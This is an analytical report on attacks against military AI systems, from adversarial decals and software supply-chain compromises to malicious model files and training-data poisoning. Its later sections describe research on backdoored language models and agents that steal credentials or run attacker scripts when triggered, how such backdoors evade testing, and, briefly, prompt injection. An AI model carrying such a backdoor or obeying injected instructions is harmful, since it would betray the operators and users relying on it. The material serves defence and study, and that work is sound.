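In this test, theft helped only a little, because an attacker who knew nothing about the target could already do most of the damage. Knowing the target helps more when the attack has to work as a decal. Shrestha and colleagues designed one decal for each of two related segmentation models and tried both decals on both models. On one model, the decal designed for it raised the failure rate by 15.2 percentage points and the other decal raised it by 6.0. On the other model, the increases were 5.6 and 3.2 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but on both models the decal designed for the target had roughly twice the effect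 of the other.

The car tests suggest that theft also helps an attacker choose an attack that works. An attacker who picked one of the 30 combinations blindly would probably have failed, while one who could test them beforehand on the vulnerable car would have known which two worked. Theft does not make an attack work at any distance, though. The patches on the Jeep failed from higher up even though their designers knew everything about the detectors.

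If the owner discovers the theft, he can change the model. The committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would hold back for this purpose. How these models are trained affects how well they resist attack. When Zhang and colleagues divided the training data among three models to keep two in reserve, each was only 10–12% accurate against an attacker with no inside knowledge, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

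### Where intrusion is the likelier route

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says cyber attacks on AI are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access". That access often decides which kind of attack is practical. A model that forecasts demand for spare parts takes its inputs from the force's own databases, not from a physical scene that an enemy could change, so attacking it requires an intrusion or an insider. A foreign intelligence service that wants to affect a whole fleet also has good reason to break in, because one altered model file can reach every drone at the next update, while a camouflage net hides one vehicle.

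A tank crew under a drone lacks the time and skills for an intrusion, but it has nets, smoke and decoys. For cameras and radars pointed at an enemy, attackers are therefore likelier to alter what the sensor detects than to break into the system, and most will probably use ordinary camouflage rather than printed patterns designed to fool the model. Intrusion is also not the obvious first choice against a language model that reads outsiders' messages, since attackers can hide instructions in those messages (prompt injection), or against any model that strangers can query freely.

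## How do compromised suppliers of software and hardware reach AI systems?

An intruder can reach the surveillance drone's detector by breaking into a company or open-source project whose software the air force installs. In 2026, attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a popular AI package, and its maintainers published detailed accounts of both attacks.

### How one credential reaches thousands of users

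A program's *dependencies* are the ready-made packages of code it needs, and most packages have dependencies of their own. A developer who installs one package may also receive dozens of others that he has never heard of.

Developers usually download packages from a *registry*. The main one for Python, the language of most AI software, is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Between 700 and 800 new projects appear there every day, and its staff rely heavily on outside researchers and users to report malicious ones. A maintainer or build pipeline publishes a new version by presenting a credential, often a token (a long secret string). Anyone who steals the token can publish a malicious version that looks like an ordinary update.

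Users can *pin* a dependency by specifying the exact version they want. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned and took the newest version. People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. A malicious release would therefore reach about 700 to 850 more installations every minute until somebody removed it. The number of affected organisations would be smaller, because an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day.

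LiteLLM translates requests for more than 100 language models into one standard format, which lets a program switch between models. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, found it in 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data. A military assistant that uses several language models might need LiteLLM. A drone's object detector would not, but a developer who works on both systems might have it on their laptop.

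Many users get LiteLLM indirectly, through other packages. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM. In March, 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions.

### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began at Trivy, an open-source program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to the internet company Akamai (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the project in late February by exploiting a misconfigured workflow, an automated job that started when an outsider proposed a change to the code. PyPI advises projects to avoid this kind of trigger because it is hard to use securely, and Trivy could have prevented the first theft by not using it.

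On 19 March the group published a malicious version of Trivy. Other projects use labels called *tags* to request a particular version of Trivy's build tool, and the group also redirected nearly all of these tags to malicious code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) counts 75 of 76 tags, and Akamai counts 76 of 77. Projects that requested a tag got the attackers' code even though they thought they had fixed the version. Requesting a *commit hash*, a fingerprint calculated from the code, would have protected them, because nobody can redirect it to different code.

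LiteLLM's build pipeline ran the Trivy scanner as a safety check without pinning it to a fixed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identified two further mistakes. First, every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Second, those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Running the scanner in a separate environment would have kept it from reading these credentials. Short-lived credentials, which the registry issues to an approved pipeline for a single release, would have given a thief very little time to use them.

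At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's main source code, so a customer who reviewed the public source would have found nothing wrong. The malware searched for database passwords, cloud service keys and keys for logging in to other machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on the affected system as stolen.

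A bug exposed the malware in version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM. That version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, and the file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer investigated after his machine ran out of memory. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer.

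Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM's notice gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI, which quarantined the releases, measured 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because it received the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 46 minutes would have come before any report. The download rates are fairly similar, about 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI, which suggests that FutureSearch's count is lower mainly because it covers a shorter period.

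Anyone who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version during the two and a half hours when the malware was available could have received it. Customers who ran the official container image were unaffected because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their pipeline after March. In *April Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer reported that they had begun to isolate its stages from one another and were helping users verify releases independently. The second attack came from outside the pipeline, through the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes.

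The table combines the reconstruction of the attack in Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) with the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The last column gives a control that could have interrupted each step.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally published the Agent Platform's master key. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. | Revoke any exposed key at once |
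| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. | Give the platform its own account, with permission only to propose changes |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker ran workflows that leaked two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records. | Withhold secrets from code that nobody has reviewed |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switched off the protections on the release process and redirected it to a lookalike copy of the code. | Require a second person to approve any change to the protections |
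| 21 October, 11:39 | The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. | Require approval from a physical device |
| 21 October, 11:40–14:20 | Users downloaded version 1.107.0 until PyPI quarantined it at 13:23 and the maintainers removed the container images at 14:20. | Delay the installation of new releases |

The controls in the first two rows look the strongest. LiteLLM had 136 days to revoke the key, and doing so would have stopped this attack even if nobody had noticed the intruder. A narrower token would have let the attacker propose changes but not take over the organisation's code.

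The later controls are less certain to work because the attacker held the owner's token. LiteLLM normally required an account locked to a device in its office to approve each release. It had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used two engineers' tokens because changing more settings would have left conspicuous entries in the logs.

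In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, so users could in principle have detected the malicious releases by checking whether they came from it. That check would not have caught the October release because, as LiteLLM acknowledged, its own pipeline built, signed and published the malware. The signature correctly identified where the release came from, but the attacker controlled the pipeline.

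PyPI recommends a *cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both attacks, because PyPI quarantined the March releases in 2 hours 32 minutes and the October release in 1 hour 44 minutes. It would also have protected users of Telnyx, a telephone-services package that TeamPCP also compromised in March, which PyPI quarantined in 3 hours 42 minutes.

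Cooldowns delay urgent fixes as well as malware, so PyPI advises users to pair them with a scanner that lets security updates through. They also work only if someone else discovers the malware first. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on researchers who proactively examine new releases. One such researcher reported the October release 27 minutes after publication.

### What the thieves took

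The October malware collected cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and login files for AI development tools. It could also extract the credentials and model settings stored in a LiteLLM server, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware could also load further code, which would let its operators change its behaviour after installation.

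Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. This fits *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense.

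Other suppliers of AI infrastructure had break-ins that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October and added three more by 3 November, including NVIDIA's Brev. It links a series of these attacks to large-scale LLMjacking. A defence vendor that builds or trains models on a rented platform depends on that platform's security as well as its own.

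The incident reports from LiteLLM and PyPI describe stolen credentials, but they do not mention an altered AI model or name a defence supplier among the victims. The lack of a named defence supplier is weak evidence that none was affected, since a contractor might not disclose a breach. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through version 1.107.0.

The credentials could still have given the thieves access to a model. If a developer at the drone's AI vendor had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the laptop he used to upload model files, the malware would have copied his cloud keys, and the thieves could have used them to steal or replace the detector. Criminals who want free computing power have little reason to do that, but a foreign intelligence service would have reason to. The vendor could reduce this risk by allowing uploads only from a separate, tightly restricted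 machine.

A closed military network would have prevented the thieves from receiving anything, because the malware sent its findings to servers on the internet. The malicious code would still have run, however, and code designed to damage a model file does not need an internet connection.

### Packages that spread and tools for agents

Attackers had compromised AI packages before 2026. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept one of its components in its own registry. In December 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The installer gave PyPI priority, so for several days people who installed PyTorch's nightly (daily test) builds on Linux received the malicious package, which collected files and login keys from their computers. Reserving the name on PyPI beforehand would have prevented this.

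The Ultralytics attack of December 2024, which PyPI analysed, is closer to the drone example because the Ultralytics package supplies popular versions of YOLO, the family of object detectors used in the camouflage tests. Attackers exploited an automated workflow to add a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A few days later they used an old token that nobody had revoked to publish more malicious versions, much as LiteLLM's attacker used a leaked key two years later. The miner stole computing power and did not change what the detectors recognised, but the attackers had code running beside the model and could have tried to tamper with it.

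Stolen credentials can also make an attack spread by itself. Malware on one developer's computer finds the developer's publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of the developer's packages, which then infect other developers' computers. If each infected package led to two more on average, the tenth round would infect 1,024, but with an average of 0.5 the spread would soon die out. Short-lived publishing credentials protect other projects as well as the one that adopts them, because they leave less for the malware to steal.

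In May 2026 researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign of this kind, which they called "Mini Shai-Hulud" after a worm that had spread through npm, the main JavaScript registry, in 2025. According to LiteLLM, the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the package. Removing unnecessary dependencies is one of the few defences that work against malicious releases nobody has detected yet.

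AI agents have added another kind of supplier, the people who publish skills. A *skill* is a set of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Users download skills from public collections much as they download packages. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a collection for the OpenClaw agent. Many told users to install a supposed prerequisite that stole their passwords.

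Scanners for malicious code may miss an agent skill whose harmful part is an ordinary English sentence. An armed force can limit the danger by letting agents load only skills that its own staff have reviewed, and by running agents without access to publishing credentials or model files. Code editor extensions carry a similar risk because they run on developers' machines. Wiz reported that TeamPCP had compromised extensions from Checkmarx, another security company, before it reached LiteLLM.

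### Hardware and firmware

An attacker could target the surveillance drone's camera, its radio, the processor that runs its detector, or the technician's laptop. All of them contain *firmware*, which is software stored in a device to control its hardware. Firmware usually starts before the operating system, and programs that start later may be unable to detect malicious firmware. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove it.

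The best-documented problem in defence hardware is fraud. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Sellers often passed off old chips as new, which makes equipment unreliable but does not give an enemy control of it. But parts of unknown origin got past major contractors' checks, and a saboteur could have used the same route.

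States have also tampered with equipment. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices in transit and installed surveillance tools. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers bought by Hezbollah. Neither operation involved AI, but both succeeded because the buyers could not detect tampering that took place before delivery.

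Most evidence about attacks on AI hardware comes from laboratories. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, showed that a program sharing an NVIDIA graphics processor with a model could change bits in the processor's memory. Changing a single bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. To run such a program on a drone, an attacker would first need to break into its systems or compromise a software supplier. Switching on the memory's error correction blocks this attack but slows the processor somewhat.

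There is no confirmed public case of a hidden circuit that alters a detector's answers when it receives a secret signal, but researchers have built malicious circuits in test chips, so such an attack is technically plausible. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to servers made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. An attacker would have to alter a chip long before delivery and get it into the right drone, whereas the LiteLLM attackers reached tens of thousands of installations within two or three hours.

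## How can a model file or a dataset carry an attack?

The drone's detector reaches the air force as a model file. The file may contain commands that run on a technician's laptop as soon as he opens it, or it may load normally but contain a detector that somebody has trained to miss certain launchers. A safer file format stops the commands but doesn't keep out the sabotaged detector, because it consists of ordinary numbers, as any other model does.

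### Files that run code when loaded

*Serialisation* means turning a model in a computer's memory into a file. Python's built-in tool for this is *pickle*. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of them create numbers and lists, but one kind fetches any installed function by name and another runs it. Pickle needs these two kinds to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands while the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

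*Safetensors*, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, removes this ability. The file holds the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no instructions to call functions. The code that defines the model's structure comes separately, so the buyer still has to trust some software from the vendor.

Pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 it appeared in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference between these figures does not show how fast pickle is disappearing, because the earlier sample included old repositories and the later one did not. Many repositories offer both pickle and safetensors files, and the safetensors copy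 protects only the people who load it.

PyTorch now has a restricted loader, on by default, that lets a pickle file use only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that, of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, 15.4% contained a model this loader would block. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models work, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

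Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. They also cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. Qin and colleagues found no attacks among popular new models. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the models' files unsafe and given no result for another 685 pickle files, but the researchers inspected all 706 by hand and judged them harmless. They did not inspect the 8,838 files that the scanner had labelled "safe" or "caution". Their sample may also have missed malicious files that did not stay online long enough to become popular.

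Most of the 21 false alarms came from versions of YOLO, the family of object detectors used in the camouflage tests. YOLO files use a Python function that attackers also use. An engineer who sees the same warning on every harmless detector may stop reading it.

The scanners also fail on some files. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files packed in unusual ways that ordinary AI software could still open, and none could read any of them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless files it could read. DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, traces what a file would do without running the risky steps and uses a language model to judge the result. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

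Even that rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for each real one, and PickleScan about 2,500. A buyer who accepts only safetensors files avoids most of the work of checking these alarms.

### Malware hidden in the weights

An attacker can also hide a program among the model's parameters, or weights. In a detector with 25 million parameters stored at 32 bits each, changing the last 8 bits of a parameter alters its value by at most about 0.003%, which should hardly affect the detector's answers. Across all the parameters, those bits total 25 megabytes, enough for a large malicious program, and antivirus software may not scan them.

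The hidden program cannot start by itself, because the software that loads the model treats it as numbers. Something else has to extract the bits, reassemble the program and run it. That could be a pickle file's instructions, a compromised library or an intruder already on the machine. An attacker with that much access could usually download malware directly, so hiding it in a model helps mainly on a closed network that blocks downloads but allows model files in. Rounding every parameter to 16 bits would destroy the program in this example, usually with little loss of accuracy.

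Kellas and colleagues note that almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle. This may be because attackers see little need to hide code in weights while pickle works, but code hidden there would also be harder to find.

### Teaching the detector to miss a launcher

Data poisoning can give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the classic method for image classifiers, in which the attacker stamps a small patch on a modest share of the training images and changes their labels. The classifier remains accurate on ordinary images but gives the attacker's answer when an image contains the patch.

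Someone at the drone's labelling contractor could add a blue square to the roofs of some launchers in the training footage and delete the boxes that label those launchers. The detector may then learn to find all launchers except those with a blue square. Months later, the enemy could hide its launchers from the drone by painting blue squares on their roofs. This requires no connection to the drone, so a closed network would not prevent it.

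Poisoned data alone often fails to produce such a detector. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used a blue square to make traffic signs disappear from the output of four detectors. They compared a method that only alters the data with one that also alters the training program to penalise the detector whenever it confidently recognises an object carrying the square. The table shows how often the signs disappeared when the square was in the same position as in training.

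| Detector | Altered data, digital test | Altered data, photos of real signs | Altered training, digital test | Altered training, photos of real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 1% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

An attacker who can change the training program therefore has a large advantage over most of these detectors. The attacker might be the vendor, an insider or an intruder in the vendor's training system.

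When label-swapping attacks used altered data alone, Faster R-CNN gave real signs the attacker's label 94% of the time but also kept the correct label 99% of the time. In a similar attack on a launcher, an operator would see two boxes, labelled "lorry" and "launcher", and would probably look again. YOLOv5 gave the wrong label 82% of the time and kept the correct one only 22% of the time, so a dishonest labeller may be enough to threaten a drone that uses YOLO.

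The signs in these tests were fairly large in the image. Dunnett and colleagues left out objects on which the square would have been less than four pixels wide. The camera on a drone high above a vehicle may not pick up the trigger at all, although a plain square should survive blurring better than the finely printed decals in the camouflage tests.

### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

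A military assistant that summarises reports is usually built on a language model trained on large amounts of web text. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of that text. This made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to poison more text to reach one per cent of a larger dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Half of the models, spread across all the sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest of these were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.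 The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount per parameter. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. The researchers counted it as a success if it raised perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable, by 50, and the poisoned models exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If success depended on that percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The same number may be enough for larger models because they learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

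Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy but of limited use to an enemy. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German, and used *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose) to teach others to obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

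An attacker may need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to steal credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The number of poisoned examples again decided whether the backdoor worked, but it never worked with fewer than 750. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also faces an upper limit, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated without the trigger.

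Teaching a model harder behaviour may take far more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to produce an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, about 500,000 documents, and then trained the models into agents on clean data. With an ordinary folder name as the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. A rare string of symbols worked on only about 10%. With only 2,500 rare-string documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

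The evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors that survived every training stage and, at a fixed share of poisoned data, were stronger in larger models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Later training may therefore disable a backdoor, but developers cannot rely on it to do so.

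Making a model worse in general is a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows

relative rise in perplexity = *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share matters, so an attacker would need more poison as the dataset grows.

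All these experiments used language models. Nobody has shown that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough to compromise an object detector, and Dunnett and colleagues found that some detectors resisted the data-only attacks even when every eligible image was poisoned.

### Getting poison into the training data

In 2023 Carlini and others showed that outsiders could alter the web data used to train AI. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker could buy an expired domain and put different pictures there. A fingerprint of each picture, recorded when the list was made, would reveal the change. An attacker could also edit Wikipedia shortly before someone copied it for training. Carlini's team estimated, according to Souly and colleagues, that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text could be manipulated this way.

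Comment sections offer a wider way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated comments on pages from a large public web archive without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that a random page would carry the poison into a training set is therefore

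0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. But 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, because the comments averaged about 38 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

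The drone's detector is less exposed to strangers on the web because much of its training data comes from military flights. An attacker would need an insider, an intrusion or a supplier to reach the footage or its labels. If developers retrain the detector on field data, the attacker could instead leave decoys where the drones will film them.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned models that scored about as well as clean ones, and the 18 benchmarks that Pallakonda and colleagues ran did not reveal the credential theft.

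Testers cannot try every trigger. A black-and white patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30, and a computer that tried a million a second would need about 40 quadrillion years to try them all. The trigger may also be an ordinary object. *DETOUR* (2026) trained detectors with a backdoor that a mug could set off from many viewpoints. But some triggers are easy to find once somebody thinks of them. For example, a tester could have exposed the credential theft by setting the clock to 2026.

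Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a programme on this in 2020 and published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), in January 2026. Testers gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify the backdoored ones.

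*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the signs become too faint. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the model's answers to search for a small change to the input that repeatedly produces the same wrong answer. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful method.

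Both methods raise false alarms, partly because clean models also learn bad shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor, so the drone's owner has a reason to fix it. But the alarm does not prove that a supplier did anything wrong.

People can also struggle to interpret what an inversion program recovers. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at pictures of recovered triggers and chose from eight descriptions. With one team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised wood grain, below the rate expected from guessing.

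Good scores in these contests may not carry over to other backdoors. Four detection programs perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the programs' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with a different kind of language model, weaker backdoors made only a small difference to the results. A less reliable backdoor could still be useful in an attack, since an enemy with many vehicles might accept a trigger that hides half of them.

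For agents, testers can look for the harmful action instead of the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and one backdoored agent then tried to steal credentials in 1.28% of requests that had no trigger. If requests are independent, about 230 of them give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. A version with additional training made such attempts half as often, so testers would need about 450 requests. They would still have to recognise the command as malicious, but that is easier than recognising that a box is missing from a drone's display.

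Defenders may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, the disappearance attack still worked more than 40% of the time in most cases. They did not test larger clean datasets, which might work better. If an air force has clean data it trusts, training a detector from scratch may be safer than repairing a suspect one.

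### Which attacks need a break-in

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Seen outside research? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file that runs commands | An upload that the victim loads, or an intrusion to replace a trusted file | Yes, on Hugging Face |
| Malware hidden in weights | An upload or an intrusion, plus a program on the victim's machine to extract it | No well-documented public case |
| Backdoored model | An upload by the model's publisher, or an intrusion at a trusted one | No confirmed case in a military system |
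| Backdoor through web text | Comments, edits or web pages | No confirmed public case |
| Backdoor through military training data | An insider, an intrusion or a compromised supplier | No confirmed public case |

The lack of confirmed backdoors is weak evidence that none exist, since attackers design them to pass tests. But the experiments show why an attacker might prefer a malicious pickle file, which runs the attacker's code as soon as someone loads it. A backdoor has to survive any later training, and it activates only when an input contains its trigger.

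Most attackers would have to break in or recruit an insider to tamper with a detector that an air force trains from scratch on its own footage. But if the air force's vendor starts from a YOLO model file published by a stranger, the stranger could tamper with the detector without doing either. Starting from a published model saves the vendor time and training data, and it may be hard to avoid for language models, which few defence suppliers can afford to train from scratch.

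## Which interfaces of a running AI system are exposed?

An attacker can still compromise a model with clean files and training data once a server loads it and starts answering requests. The easiest interfaces for an outsider to find are on model servers that their owners have connected to the internet, often by accident.

### Models left open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. By default it answers only requests from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and it does not ask for a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer are open at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the machines only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all detections.

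Anyone who finds an open server can use the owner's computing power, ask about any documents the model can search, and send the many queries that model extraction requires. They can also exploit flaws in the server software, such as CVE-2024-37032, which became public in 2024 and let attackers take over Ollama servers older than version 0.1.34.

About 48% of the machines advertised "tool calling", the ability to ask other programs to act. SentinelLABS considers tool calling combined with open access the most serious risk. But Ollama takes the "tool calling" label from the model, so the label does not show that the owner has connected any tools. An armed force could scan its own internet addresses in the same way to find forgotten test servers.

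### Inference servers and cluster software

Large organisations usually run their models on dedicated inference servers, which receive video frames or questions and return the model's answers. An attacker who controls the server can copy the model, read the inputs and change the answers.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider without a password could have taken over Triton, a widely used inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and another feature then let the outsider read and write there. *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the main flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and lists all versions before 25.07 as affected. NVIDIA released the fix 81 days after Wiz reported the problem. Until then, owners depended on keeping outsiders away from the server.

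GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) knew of no attacks using this flaw on 6 August 2025. CISA recorded this about two hours after the flaw entered the catalogue, so the entry doesn't show whether attacks happened later.

vLLM, a server for language models, has had a flaw much like the one in pickle files. In versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, an optional component called Mooncake accepted pickled data from the network, so anyone who could reach it could run commands on the server (CVE-2025-32444). Loading the model from a safetensors file would not have prevented this, because the dangerous data arrived after the model was running.

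Ray, which spreads AI work such as training over many machines, has been easier to attack. By default, its job service runs the programs it receives without checking who sent them. The security firm Bishop Fox reported this as a vulnerability in 2023. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* lists versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and includes the vendor's reply that the report is irrelevant because Ray is intended only for strictly controlled networks. No patch removes the behaviour. Users of version 2.52.0 or later can require a token, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

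Many owners put Ray on the internet anyway. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 against organisations in education, biopharmaceuticals, cryptocurrency and other sectors. Security researchers called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. The attackers ran cryptocurrency miners and stole secrets and data.

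*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduler to spread malware to every machine in a cluster. To avoid notice, they limited their cryptocurrency miners to about 60% of the processors. They also shut down rival criminals' miners. After GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, they took five days to set up again on GitHub.

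Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were decoys, and the researchers did not count how many of the real servers attackers had compromised. An attacker with the same access to a cluster that was retraining the drone's detector could have copied the footage or replaced the finished model.

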